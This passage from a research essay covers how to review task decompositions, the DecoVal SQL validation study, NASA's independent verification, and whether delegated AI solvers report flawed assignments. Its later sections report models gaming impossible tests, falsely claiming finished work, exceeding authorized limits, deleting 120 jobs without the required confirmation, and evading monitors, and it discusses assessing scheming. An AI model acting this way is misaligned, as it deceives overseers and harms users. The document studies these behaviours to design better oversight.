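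Doctors make the same kind of error. In *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995) gave 59 hospital doctors the case of a young woman with lower-right abdominal pain. Half judged the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The other half judged a longer list that also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease.

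With the short list, the doctors gave "none of the above" an average probability of 50%. With the long list, the diagnoses it had covered added up to 69%, and the probability of gastroenteritis fell from 31% to 16%. The doctors knew the short list left out something important, perhaps because appendicitis is such a familiar cause of this pain, but they still gave the omitted diagnoses too little weight.

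A short list can also change what people do. Redelmeier and colleagues told 148 medical students about a woman with lupus, a fever and a headache. When the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible diagnosis, 20% of the students recommended a CAT scan of the head. When it mentioned five possible diagnoses, including an infection inside the skull, 32% did. Both descriptions said that many diagnoses were possible.

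The paper recommends breaking broad categories into specific possibilities. For the bridge, this would mean replacing "other structural problems" with erosion, corrosion, fatigue and so on. Knowledge of the subject also helps. In *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* (2000), people who knew more about it were less biased by missing branches but still did not fully correct for them.

That study also found that people who had to come up with more reasons for a failure gave a smaller share to "all other problems" than people who had to come up with fewer. Finding many reasons felt difficult, and they apparently took the difficulty as a sign that other problems were rare. Less knowledgeable participants relied on this feeling, while more knowledgeable ones relied on the reasons they had recalled. A reviewer who struggles to think of a tenth way for a bridge to collapse should therefore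 check the nine already on the list rather than treat the struggle as evidence that Ana's split is complete.

### DecoVal: reviewing an answer in blocks

A reviewer can also judge the work piece by piece instead of forming one overall impression. Zhang, Roy and Yang (2027), in *Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation*, tested this with DecoVal, a system that helps people check SQL database queries that an LLM has written from questions in English. A person or another LLM must decide whether the query answers the question, with no correct query to compare it with. Running the query may not reveal an error, because a wrong query can return plausible results.

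DecoVal cuts the finished query into smaller queries, called blocks, and gives each block its own question. The judge decides whether each block answers its question. If the judge rejects any block, the system rejects the whole query.

In one example, the original question is about the average yearly revenue from orders of certain parts, counting only orders for less than 20% of the average quantity for that part. DecoVal makes four blocks, which find the eligible parts, the threshold for a given part, the orders below the threshold, and the yearly revenue from those orders. Suppose the LLM left out the link between the threshold and the part, so the query compares every order with the average for all parts. This error is easy to miss in the full query but stands out in the threshold block, because the block's question is about a given part and its SQL has no place to enter one.

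The blocks have to recombine into the original query, errors included, or the judge would be checking a different query. Conventional software splits the query, so an LLM can't quietly correct or change it. The software only reorders certain steps and moves filters in ways that provably leave the result the same. It then recombines the blocks and confirms that they match the original.

The questions for the blocks also have to fit together. Zhang and colleagues call them consistent if they meet three conditions:

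- The judge's description of each input matches the question for the block that produces it.
- Any fact the judge may rely on, such as "each part appears only once", follows from the database's own rules and the questions for earlier blocks.
- The question for the last block is the original question.

A block is locally correct if it answers its own question, assuming its inputs are as described. The soundness result is that the whole query is correct if the blocks recombine into it, the questions are consistent, and every block is locally correct.

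If the questions are consistent and every block is locally correct, the blocks that read only stored tables return results that match their descriptions. The blocks that use those results then receive what their judges assumed, so their own results are right too. The same reasoning applies to each later block, up to the last one, which answers the original question. A wrong query with consistent questions must therefore contain at least one wrong block, and a judge who makes no mistakes will find it.

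The last condition matters most for omissions. If the earlier questions leave out something necessary, the last block can't answer the original question from its inputs, and its judge may notice. But as with the KAOS conditions, a judge who has never heard of riverbed erosion won't see that the foundations are missing.

DecoVal also can't guarantee the first condition, because LLMs write the questions and the descriptions of the inputs. As one precaution, the LLM writing a block's question doesn't see that block's SQL, so it can't simply restate what the query does. Zhang and colleagues leave more reliable ways of writing the questions to future research.

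### What people and models caught

Zhang and colleagues invited 218 students with database training to a study, and 20 volunteered. Each student judged one query as a whole and another in blocks, without help from an LLM. When the query was wrong, students who saw it whole caught the error in 4 of 11 cases (36%), and students who saw blocks caught it in 10 of 11 (91%). Nobody rejected a correct query, though each format had only six judgments of correct queries.

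The errors included a limit that kept only one of several tied results and a division that dropped the decimals from an average. In nine of the ten rejections, the students working with blocks also pointed to the faulty block or to one that used its result. They took longer on wrong queries, with a median of 931 seconds against 486, partly because they had to judge the remaining blocks even after finding an error.

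If the judgments are independent, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time (Fisher's exact test). But the study used only four different wrong queries, so the gain could be much smaller for other kinds of error.

The experiments with LLM judges were larger and the gains smaller. They used 305 queries, of which 243 were wrong. These are the results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol:

| Method | Wrong queries caught (of 243) | Correct queries rejected (of 62) |
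|---|---|---|
| One look at the whole query | 61 | 6 |
| As many looks at the whole query as DecoVal has blocks | 83 | 6 |
| DecoVal | 97 | 8 |
| DecoVal and one look at the whole query | 110 | 9 or 10 |

DecoVal caught 36 additional errors, but repeated looks at the whole query would have added 22 anyway. Even with blocks, the model missed 60% of the wrong queries. DecoVal cost about $0.08 per query, compared with $0.02 for one look at the whole query.

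Smaller blocks are easier to judge, but each extra judgment is another chance to reject a correct query. If a judge wrongly rejects 10% of correct blocks, and these mistakes are independent, a correct query with five blocks has a 41% chance of rejection (1 − 0.9⁵). To balance these effects, DecoVal estimates how likely a particular judge is to get each block right, multiplies the estimates and, on a logarithmic scale, subtracts a small penalty for each extra judgment. For illustration, suppose a judge has a 60% chance of judging one large block correctly. Cutting it into two blocks with an 85% chance each raises the overall chance to 72%, but if the smaller blocks have a 75% chance each, it falls to 56%.

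Zhang and colleagues tested three models. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, changing the block size mostly traded one kind of error for the other. The average of the share of wrong queries caught and the share of correct queries accepted varied by less than three percentage points, and using blocks mostly made these models stricter. For GPT-5.6 Sol, that average rose from 56.9% with whole queries to 62.7% with DecoVal's standard blocks, so the blocks made it better at telling correct queries from wrong ones.

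Reviewing the whole query caught 13 errors that DecoVal missed, some of them in how the steps fitted together. In one case, an early step kept rows that had no match in another table, and a later step turned each of those rows into an extra line in the result. The two steps were in different blocks, and each looked right on its own. Given the soundness result, either the questions were inconsistent or the judge misjudged one of the blocks. A reviewer who saw both steps together did not have to rely on a description of what passed between them.

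DecoVal starts with a finished answer and divides it in a way that provably fits back together, so the 91% measures how often errors in an answer are found when the split is sound, not how often bad splits are detected. If the town reviewed its bridge report by judging the deck, pier and road sections separately, the review would repeat Ana's omission. A fairer comparison for splits would give reviewers a plan with a missing part and count how often they name that part.

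### Ought: judging one step of an argument

Ought (2020) split the review of arguments written in ordinary language among participants. Each argument made a claim about a movie review and supported it with smaller claims, which in turn could rest on quotations from the review. A participant saw one claim and its immediate support, but not the rest of the argument or the movie review, and estimated how likely the claim was to be true given that support. Ought contrasts this with debate, proposed by Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, in which AI systems argue opposing sides before a judge who usually reads the whole exchange.

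With this method, participants caught some invalid arguments by finding an implausible step. But participants often disagreed about whether a step was valid, and Ought considered the method brittle even for arguments of one to five steps. Ought expected better results from larger trees, kinds of evidence besides quotations, and different instructions.

Missing context may explain some of the disagreement. Suppose the quotation "a visual triumph" is used to support the claim that a critic liked a film. The step looks strong, but the critic may call the story unbearable in the next sentence. Participants who can't see that sentence have to guess whether someone chose the quotation selectively, and they will guess differently. In DecoVal, by contrast, the judge sees all the SQL in a block, and SQL has an exact meaning. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to show how much missing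 context matters, but they suggest that judging parts separately works better when the judge can see everything needed to assess each part.

### How to review the whole problem

Suppose the town asks a third engineer, Clara, to review Ana's split. The evidence so far suggests the following procedure:

1. Clara reads the town's original request before any summary that Ana has written.
2. She writes down what a correct answer needs, and why, before she sees the split.
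3. She compares her list with the split item by item, including the conditions on each item, and then reads the split as a whole.

| What Clara thinks the answer needs | What Ana's split contains | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The deck can bear the heaviest axle | "Estimate the strength of the deck" | Unclear, so Clara asks which load Ana means |
| The piers hold in flood season | Pier strength at low water | Distortion |
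| The foundations hold in flood season | Nothing | Omission |
| The truck fits on the road | Road width | Covered |

The case for reading the original request rests mostly on reasoning. If Ana's summary drops "next month", Clara is in the same position as the pier engineer who couldn't tell Ashford from Brampton. VeriMAP's equation problem also supports it, because the checker that saw only the rearranged equation accepted a false solution. Neither the fault-tree experiments nor DecoVal compared reviewers who read the request with reviewers who read a summary.

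The fault-tree experiments indirectly support making the list first, since people who see a short list give too little weight to what is missing from it. The experiments varied the list people saw, not whether they wrote their own beforehand. Clara's list will also have gaps, and Eckhardt and Lee's result suggests that many will be the same as Ana's.

Past failures can help Clara think of more items. Slovic and colleagues list several that experts had overlooked. The designers of the DC-10 aircraft hadn't realized that a loss of pressure in the cargo compartment would destroy vital control systems. At the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their cables ran close together, a hidden physical dependence. Levees made floods rarer but encouraged people to build on flood plains, so the floods that did occur were far more destructive.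 Clara could turn these into questions about how one part's failure affects another, what the parts share, and how people will respond to the result. She shouldn't rely on local memory alone. Slovic and colleagues cite Robert Kates's finding that people living on flood plains had trouble imagining floods worse than those they had experienced.

DecoVal gives some support for comparing item by item, because both people and models caught more errors when they judged parts separately. It also supports the final reading of the whole, which caught errors in how the parts fitted together. Both findings are about answers, so applying them to splits is an extrapolation. In the final reading, Clara can suppose that every subtask returns a favorable result and look for a way the bridge could still collapse. This informally tests whether the subtasks imply the goal.

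Clara's review takes less work than Ben's independent re-split because she doesn't have to write complete assignments or a combining rule. If she makes her list before seeing Ana's work, her review still provides much of what a second split would.

### Independent review at NASA

NASA has built this kind of outside review into its organization as independent verification and validation (IV&V). Verification checks whether a product meets its specification, and validation checks whether it does what its users need. Software can fully meet a faulty specification, so whole-problem review is more like validation than verification.

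SpaceRef's *NASA OIG*, a summary of a report by the agency's inspector general, describes a review in which engineers other than the original developers assess whether software will meet its requirements, including those for safety, cost and schedule. NASA's chief engineer selects projects for this review each year. According to NASA's software engineering handbook, the reviewers base their conclusions on development documents, the project's particular risks and the software's intended behavior, and report those conclusions to the project team. Such a system can have gaps. In the case of the Mars Climate Orbiter, investigators couldn't determine whether an independent team had verified the ground software that contained the unit error.

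*Rocket science and big money*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, examines a 2006 report in which NASA's IV&V facility claimed a benefit of $1.6 billion for that fiscal year, close to a tenth of NASA's budget. Personnel costs were $19 million, so the claimed return was 83 to 1.

The essay traces this figure to the widespread belief that software errors cost more to fix the later someone finds them. The figure is therefore an estimate of avoided costs, and it depends on how much each error would have cost later. A return on investment should also count only gains that the investment caused. If the developers' own tests would have found an error a week later, IV&V saved a week's delay, not the cost of a failure in space.

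A comparison with similar projects that had no independent review would be better evidence. *Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (1998) describes such a study, funded by NASA's Langley Research Center. Two groups developed software, and only one had an independent verification and validation (IV&V) team. The study was meant to test whether IV&V leads to earlier fault detection, quicker repairs and a more robust product. But with only one group on each side, any difference could reflect the developers' skill as easily as the reviewers' work.

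Between the 1970s and 1999, NASA released 22 versions of the software that piloted the Space Shuttle. Zelkowitz and Rus (2004) point out that some of the usual measures of finding and repairing defects don't work for software with so many releases. For example, an error found in one version may have been introduced several versions earlier, so counting it against the latest version would give a misleading picture of both the developers and the reviewers.

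Even a sound count of software defects would combine those caused by coding mistakes with those caused by bad splits. Researchers could study bad splits separately by planting omissions and distortions in project plans, much as Schneider and colleagues planted faults in a requirements document. They could show some reviewers the plan immediately, ask others to list what the project needs before seeing it, and count how many planted errors each group finds.

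## Will solvers who doubt their assignment say so?

The pier engineer may know things about the river that neither Ana nor Clara thought of. Escalation puts such knowledge to use, but it fixes a bad split only if four steps all succeed:

1. Noticing. The engineer realizes that the assignment may be wrong, and not merely difficult.
2. Reporting. She says so, instead of handing in a figure for low water.
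3. Reaching. Her report gets to somebody who can change the split. A note in the margin of her calculations may not.
4. Acting. That person looks into the doubt and, if it is justified, changes the split.

The chance that a bad assignment gets fixed is the product of the four steps' success rates, each measured among the cases that passed the previous step. If every step succeeds 80% of the time, the town fixes 41% of its bad assignments (0.8⁴). If solvers notice only 20% of bad assignments, the town can fix at most 20%, even if the other three steps always succeed.

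### What solvers notice

In *Lost in Delegation*, Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026) tested delegation on lists of simple factual questions, such as the release years of five books or the economic growth of four countries. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and the open models GPT-OSS and Qwen. In one setup, a single agent searched the web itself. In another, called forced delegation, an orchestrator (the splitter) had to send the items to executors (the solvers). Each executor was a fresh copy of the same model that could search the web but saw only its own assignment. The orchestrator saw only each executor's final answer. In a third, the orchestrator could choose to answer from memory.

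| Setup | Accuracy on older facts | Accuracy on recent facts |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent with web search | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| No web search | 0.53 | 0.01 |

The recent facts were from after the models' training data ended. The results behind the averages differ widely. On recent growth figures, GPT-5's score fell from 0.89 when it worked alone to 0.35 when it was forced to delegate, while Qwen did better with forced delegation in six of eight comparisons.

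The items were independent, so the right split was clearly one item per executor. Orchestrators nearly always made that split, but they often distorted the subtasks by adding details the user had not given. Under forced delegation, when GPT-5 specified whether a title was a book, a film or something else, it was right 93% of the time for older books and 6% of the time for recent ones. When asked about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez, it told an executor to find the release year of the Lord Huron song of that name. The executor answered 2015, which was correct for the song.

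That executor could not have noticed the error, because the song exists and the question about it was sensible. Another executor had a better chance of noticing one. GPT-5 had asked it for the year of a film called *The Calamity Club*, which is a 2026 novel by Kathryn Stockett. The novel turned up in the search results three times, but the executor guessed 1913 and the orchestrator passed that on as the answer. The executor could not know that "film" was the orchestrator's guess and not the user's word. If the assignment had included the original question, the executor could have compared the two.

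Newer models are good at noticing problems in material they can see. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a test in which a model had to analyze a dataset with existing code. Either the data had a planted flaw, such as missing values, or the code mishandled the data, for example by treating broken measurements as zeros. Opus 5 pointed out the problem in every case, as did the slightly older Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5. However, Anthropic calls these errors obvious, and the model had both the data and the code, whereas an executor looking for a song has neither the novel nor the question about it.

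### What they report

Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, measured what models do when they can see a contradiction in their assignment. They took programming tasks with automatic tests and changed the tests to conflict with the written task. For example, if the correct output for some input was 2, a test might require 3. The models were told to follow the written task, so any program that passed all the tests violated that instruction. The tasks were 103 short puzzles and 349 repairs to real software projects.

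How often models broke the rules on the puzzles depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. GPT-5 broke them 92% of the time when instructed to implement the written task and pass all the tests, but 1% of the time when instructed to stop and explain any flawed test it found. The same change lowered the rate for OpenAI's o3 from more than 85% to 33%. On ordinary puzzles, the choice of instructions made no statistically significant difference to the models' scores.

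On the software projects, telling models to stop and explain had a much smaller effect. Compared with looser instructions, it reduced rule-breaking from 66% to 54% for GPT-5 and from 55% to 50% for Claude Opus 4.1. Zhong and colleagues then let a model that found an error in the task submit a set phrase asking for human help, which ended the run immediately.

| Model | Rule-breaking when told to stop and explain | With the option to ask for human help |
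|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54% | 9% |
| o3 | 49% | 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 50% | Only a little lower |

One plausible explanation is that "stop" had meant little before, because nothing the models could submit counted as stopping. They had to keep going for a fixed number of turns, and after each failed submission they received the test results and another chance. But the option also came with its own instruction and shortened some runs, leaving less time to break the rules, so the experiment does not isolate the reason. The result for Opus 4.1 also shows that some models make little use of a way out.

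Models given the option to ask for help did slightly worse on the ordinary, solvable versions of the tasks, as would be expected if they sometimes asked for help without needing it. The published rates measure rule-breaking, not how often a request for help correctly identified the fault.

Zhong and colleagues found that models broke the rules more often when the original version of a task was easy than when it was hard. Offering a way out only for difficult subtasks would therefore miss many of the cases where solvers need one.

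If a solver doesn't report a problem in its work, someone else has to find it. Zhong and colleagues had two Claude models check run records for rule-breaking. The models caught 86% to 89% of it on the puzzles but only 42% to 65% on the software projects, where they sometimes accepted a plausible excuse.

### Later models

AI companies now run similar tests and publish the results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) reports two of these results from spring 2026. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had completed the task in 29% of samples, compared with 7% for the earlier GPT-5.4. The two tests measure different things, so they do not show which model is more honest.

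The 45% is a default rate, and an instruction not to cheat lowered it to 12.5%. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online digest of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the same kind of instruction lowered that model's rate from 37.5% to 20% and the older Opus 4.6's from 45% to 37.5%. All these percentages are multiples of 2.5, which would fit about 40 attempts per model, so the smaller differences could easily be chance. On impossible tasks that involved operating a computer's graphical interface, the rate with the instruction was lower for Mythos Preview (3.8%, down from 13.3%) but higher for Opus 4.6 (31.6%, up from 24%). A prompt that works for one model and one kind of task therefore needs to be tested again before it is relied on for others.

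Anthropic's later models appear to report more problems. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8, from May, describes the model as much less likely than any earlier one to leave flawed code unreported. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 added that the new model was less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim it had finished a task. But it was also more willing than other recent models to say something it knew to be false when told to in its standing instructions, if it judged the harm to be low. That is a weakness for escalation, because the splitter often writes the solver's instructions in a delegated task.

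A model can also have a doubt and settle it privately. In one of Anthropic's simulated cases, Opus 5 received a reminder that it needed the user's explicit confirmation before deleting anything. It quoted the reminder in its private reasoning, decided that an earlier request to "clean up the batch" was confirmation enough, and deleted 120 jobs without asking. Anthropic also found a surprising number of cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure about. A splitter who reads only the final answer would not learn of the doubt.

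OpenAI's results both improved and worsened during 2026. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 went beyond what the user intended more often than GPT-5.5. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that in about one in 400 real coding tasks by OpenAI employees, GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would probably not expect and would strongly object to. OpenAI blamed this partly on "overeagerness to complete the task", which is nearly the opposite of what escalation needs.

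To evaluate GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI built a test of whether a model stays within its authorized limits when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, exceeded them 48% of the time, and Astra never did. OpenAI cautioned in an update to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in other settings. The UK AI Security Institute found out-of-scope actions in up to 12% of its simulated runs when the instructions left it unclear whether Astra could use the internet. A solver that gives up quietly also stays within its limits, but the splitter still has to find out why the subtask failed.

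### Whether the report gets through

When websites refused access to the agents in *Lost in Delegation*, single agents still answered 73% of the affected items correctly, against 54% under forced delegation. Some of this gap may reflect which items ran into trouble, but a single agent also has an advantage because it sees the refusal and can try another source. An orchestrator learns of the refusal only if the executor reports it. In one case, the orchestrator told an executor to use the World Bank's website, which blocked automated visitors. The executor did not report this, and the orchestrator kept sending requests that ran into the same block.

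Stojanovska and colleagues told executors to report any page they could not open, and tested this instruction on the recent growth figures.

| Model and setup | Before | Executors told to report failures | Single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, optional delegation | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5, forced delegation | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.89 |
| GPT-OSS, optional delegation | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| GPT-OSS, forced delegation | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.77 |

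With the instruction, GPT-5 recovered about a sixth of the accuracy it had lost by delegating, and GPT-OSS got worse. The test used only 30 lists of four countries, so each accuracy is uncertain by roughly ±0.1. The instruction may have had no real effect on either model, and it clearly did not restore all the accuracy GPT-5 had lost. Knowing that a page is blocked helps only if the orchestrator can work out what to try next.

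Reports also fail to arrive for organizational reasons. In Yu and colleagues' simulated company, an agent asked for a missing text after the agent that sent the order had stopped. The Mars Climate Orbiter's navigators discussed their doubts by e-mail, where nobody was required to respond. Automated systems can include a route for these reports. Seed-Prover sends disproved lemmas back to the splitter, and Meta-Agent re-splits the task after a structural failure.

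A disproof is hard to dismiss, but most reports leave room for judgment, and the recipient may judge badly. One GPT-OSS executor correctly reported that the novel *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016. The orchestrator recalled the date as 2022 and concluded that the executor was wrong. Such challenges were rare, occurring for only 0.2% to 0.3% of correct answers. More often, orchestrators accepted no answer and repeated the question, which happened after 6.4% of correct answers about older facts and 8.8% of those about recent ones. Repeating the question can be a sensible precaution, but it requires another search.

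Those rates are for ordinary answers. A report that the assignment is wrong could fare worse, because it contradicts the recipient's own work. The orchestrator that got the novel's date wrong judged the executor's answer against the same wrong date. If Ana believes the river hardly rises in spring, that belief shaped her split and will also shape how she reads the pier engineer's warning.

### The cost of false alarms

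Suppose a project has 1,000 subtasks, 30 of which are bad, and solvers flag 60% of the bad ones and 5% of the good ones.

| | Bad subtasks | Good subtasks | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18 | 48.5 | 66.5 |
| Not flagged | 12 | 921.5 | 933.5 |
| Total | 30 | 970 | 1,000 |

Only 18 of the 66.5 flags expected on average are right, or about 27%. More generally, if a share b of subtasks is bad, solvers flag a share h of the bad ones and a share f of the good ones, then

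share of flags that are right = b × h / (b × h + (1 − b) × f)

Most flags are wrong here, even though solvers are twelve times as likely to flag a bad subtask as a good one, because good subtasks are so much more common. Reducing false alarms raises the share of flags that are right more than catching additional errors does. If solvers flagged 90% of bad subtasks instead of 60%, 36% of flags would be right. If they still flagged 60% of bad subtasks but flagged only 1% of good ones instead of 5%, 65% of flags would be right.

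Flags can be worth investigating even when only 27% of them are correct. If each flag takes ten minutes to investigate, the team spends about 11 hours and finds 18 bad subtasks, or 37 minutes for each. That is worth doing whenever a bad subtask would take more than 37 minutes to fix later. Investigating all 1,000 subtasks would take 167 hours, or more than five hours for each bad one found. Investigating only the flags misses the 12 bad subtasks that nobody flagged, so the absence of a flag is only mild evidence that a subtask is sound. It lowers the chance that the subtask is bad from 3% to 1.3%.

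The greater danger is that people stop reading the flags. Someone who has opened a dozen and found nine mistaken may start to dismiss the rest. If they dismiss half of the justified flags, the project fixes 9 bad subtasks instead of 18. Grouping similar flags helps, since one missing date may lead 20 solvers to ask the same question, and a single answer settles all 20.

### Designing a way to object

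A solver needs to know the purpose of the subtask and the original question. This information lets the pier engineer tell Ashford from Brampton, so she can object in Brampton and get on with the work in Ashford. The assignment might read: "Can the piers carry a 60-tonne truck? The town wants to know whether one can cross next month."

It also helps to separate what the questioner said from what the splitter added. Stojanovska and colleagues point out that banning added details would do harm because some are useful. One orchestrator correctly named the author of a novel called *Sebring*, which helped the executor find the right book. A splitter can keep such details and label them as guesses. A note such as "Probably a film, but the user did not say so" would have left the other executor free to report a novel.

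However, there are good reasons to keep solvers isolated. Language models often do worse with longer text, and reading it costs money. Isolation also keeps solvers' judgments independent. If the deck engineer knows that the pier engineer has approved the truck, she may look less hard for problems. A solver who sees the whole problem may also try to solve it instead of doing the assigned part.

These objections are stronger for some kinds of context than for others. Adding a 200-token question to 20 assignments takes 4,000 tokens. Sending the splitter the full record of 20 solvers' work, at 20,000 tokens each, takes 400,000 and cancels most of what delegation saved. A solver also learns nothing about other solvers' results from seeing the question. In most cases, a solver should therefore see the original question but not other solvers' answers. If the question is a document of several hundred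 pages, the splitter can attach it for solvers to consult when in doubt.

Solvers should be able to submit "This assignment is wrong" as a result. If the form has only a box for tonnes, the engineer is likely to write a number. The drop from 54% to 9% for GPT-5 is the best evidence for this rule, but the effect on Opus 4.1 was weak, so a team has to test it with its own solvers. The form should also include a space for the solver to say what would settle the doubt. The town can answer "Is this for low water or flood season?" in a minute, but "I have concerns about the piers" could take a day to investigate.

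Scoring must also reward flags, or at least not penalize them. Suppose a solver gets a credit of 1 for an accepted result and s for a flag. Let m be the chance that a made-up result passes, and g the chance that honest work on a sound subtask passes. A solver who only wants credit will flag an impossible subtask if s is greater than m, and will do the work on a sound one if s is less than g. The monitors in *ImpossibleBench* missed 35% to 58% of the rule-breaking on software projects, so m might be 0.5. With g at 0.9, a credit of 0.7 for flags would work. If a flag earns nothing, as under any rule that counts only completed tasks, making up a result always earns more credit on average. Better detection of made-up results lowers m, which widens the range of values for s that work. This helps especially with hard subtasks, where g is low and solvers might otherwise flag to avoid the work.

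This scheme fails for tentative doubts. A solver who thinks there is a 27% chance that the subtask is impossible expects 0.73 × 0.9 + 0.27 × 0.5 = 0.79 from submitting a result, so she keeps quiet. The remedy is to let solvers attach a doubt to an ordinary result without penalty. The pier engineer can then submit "80 tonnes at low water" and add that she has not considered floods, and she loses nothing if the town already knows about them.

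Finally, flags should go to someone other than the splitter, or at least to both. Ana can often answer fastest because she knows what she meant, but she should not be the only judge of whether her own assignment was wrong. Clara is a better choice because she has read the town's request and made her own list. No experiment described here compared the two routes, so this advice rests on the reasoning about shared beliefs and on examples such as the misdated novel. When an AI system made the split, a different model or a person should read at least the highest-stakes flags.

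## Do the checks work when experts cannot tell whether an answer is right?

The town will eventually find out whether its bridge holds, and Lean rejects an invalid proof at once. Some research questions have neither kind of feedback, including those in automated alignment research, where AI agents study whether the next AI model is safe. Researchers cannot safely answer that question by releasing the model and watching what it does.

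Bowkis and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute examine a plan in which each generation of agents studies its successor. This research produces an overall safety assessment, which estimates the probability that the new model is not scheming (covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden objective). If that probability is high enough, developers deploy the model, which then helps to assess the next one. Bowkis and colleagues assume that the agents are not sabotaging the research, and ask what could still go wrong.

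The difficult cases are tasks that have no clear standard of success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed. One such task is deciding what a test result means. An honesty test shows how a model behaves during the test, but the original question is how it will behave when it could do serious harm. Another is combining many uncertain results into one estimate. If the work is split into running studies and then combining them into a probability, distortion can enter when each result is interpreted, and hidden dependence between the results can skew the combined estimate.

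Scientists in other fields also make such misjudgments but usually correct them. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, until experiments and a better theory led them to drop the idea. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers may not get that chance, because an overly optimistic assessment could put a dangerous model into use before anyone finds the mistake.

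### Ten sound papers and a wrong conclusion

Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next model is not scheming. An invented example shows how much the rule for combining this evidence matters. Suppose the odds of danger start at even (a 50% chance) and each paper halves them. If the papers are independent, the odds after all ten are 1 to 1,024, a risk of about 0.1%.

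Now suppose all ten rest on one theory of why AI models behave as they do. The theory has a 20% chance of being false, and if it is false, the papers are uninformative and the risk is still 50%. Suppose also that the papers' results do not change the 20%. Then

risk = 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 50% ≈ 10%

That is about a hundred times the first figure, although every paper may be free of errors and even state that its conclusion depends on the theory. Reading the papers one at a time would not reveal the problem.

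| Evidence | Risk that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| Ten independent papers | 0.1% |
| Ten papers that share the theory | 10.1% |
| Twenty papers that share the theory | 10.0% |
| Ten papers that share the theory, plus one that doesn't need it | 5.3% |
| Ten papers that share the theory, after a check lowers its chance of being false to 5% | 2.6% |

Adding ten more papers that depend on the theory barely reduces the risk, while adding one that doesn't depend on it nearly halves the risk. Testing the theory itself reduces the risk even more.

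Some shared assumptions are easy to spot, as when two papers use the same technique for examining a model's internal workings. Others are harder to spot because they come from the agents' common training or from biases that human reviewers share. Comparing papers two at a time can also miss a dependence. Suppose three studies have four equally likely outcomes: only the first is wrong, only the second, only the third, or all three. Each study is then wrong half the time, and any two are both wrong a quarter of the time, as they would be if they were independent. But all three are wrong together a quarter of the time, twice as often as independence would predict.

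The pattern can also change suddenly. If a new model learns to influence its own training, every paper that ruled this out becomes unreliable at the same time.

Relying on a few key papers would make the evidence easier to combine, but the assessment would depend on who chose them. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that agents could instead run a small number of new studies designed to capture what a large body of research has shown, which people could check more easily. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies alone, and its success would measure how much they had captured. However, if the original conclusions all depended on a false theory, studies that reproduced them perfectly would probably depend on it too.

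A recomposition check can help here if each paper lists its assumptions, because the checker can then look for assumptions that several papers share. Escalation helps less, because an agent that writes one paper can report that it relies on the theory but can't know that nine other papers do too. An independent re-split may start from the same theory, especially if the second splitter is a similar model.

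### Can reviewers recognize good research?

Whole-problem review requires someone to judge the research, and Bowkis and colleagues expect this to be harder when the research is automated. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that people notice. Agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would, such as naming a test for scheming "scheming_test.py", which could let the model under test detect that it is being tested. Agents can also produce more papers than people have time to read, and some of their arguments may be beyond human understanding.

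AI reviewers could read everything, but so far they are poor judges of research ideas. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how often models agree with experienced researchers about which of two AI safety proposals is better. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, three for each of 45 research questions, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four of the researchers scored each set of three independently, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

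The researchers' first scores were a weak standard. When one researcher preferred a proposal, researchers from the other pair agreed 53% of the time, which is close to chance. Agreement rose to 68% for preferences that people held with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, and limited how often any one proposal could appear. They estimate human agreement on the remaining 92 pairs at 77%, but this estimate combines scores from different people. For the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

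The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' labels 60% of the time, but only 48% with little reasoning effort. Most other models scored within the range of chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which do very well on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, luck alone can move a score by about ten points, so even the lowest score, about 41%, does not show that a model's judgment is worse than chance.

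Errors add up when a lab uses such a judge to choose among many plans. Suppose eight plans compete in a knockout, so the best one has to win three comparisons. If the judge is right 60% of the time and its errors are independent, the best plan wins 22% of the time. This rises to 46% if the judge is right 77% of the time. Random choice would pick the best plan 12.5% of the time.

The 18 pairs in which both proposals address the same research question are the most relevant to comparing two splits. Fable 5 scored 69% on the other 74 pairs, which implies that it was right on only about a quarter of these 18. This is partly because models judged the proposals by how well they answered the question, although the instructions told them not to focus on that. Hiding the question raised the models' accuracy on these pairs by 17 percentage points. This result doesn't justify hiding the original question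 from someone reviewing a split, since the split has to answer it.

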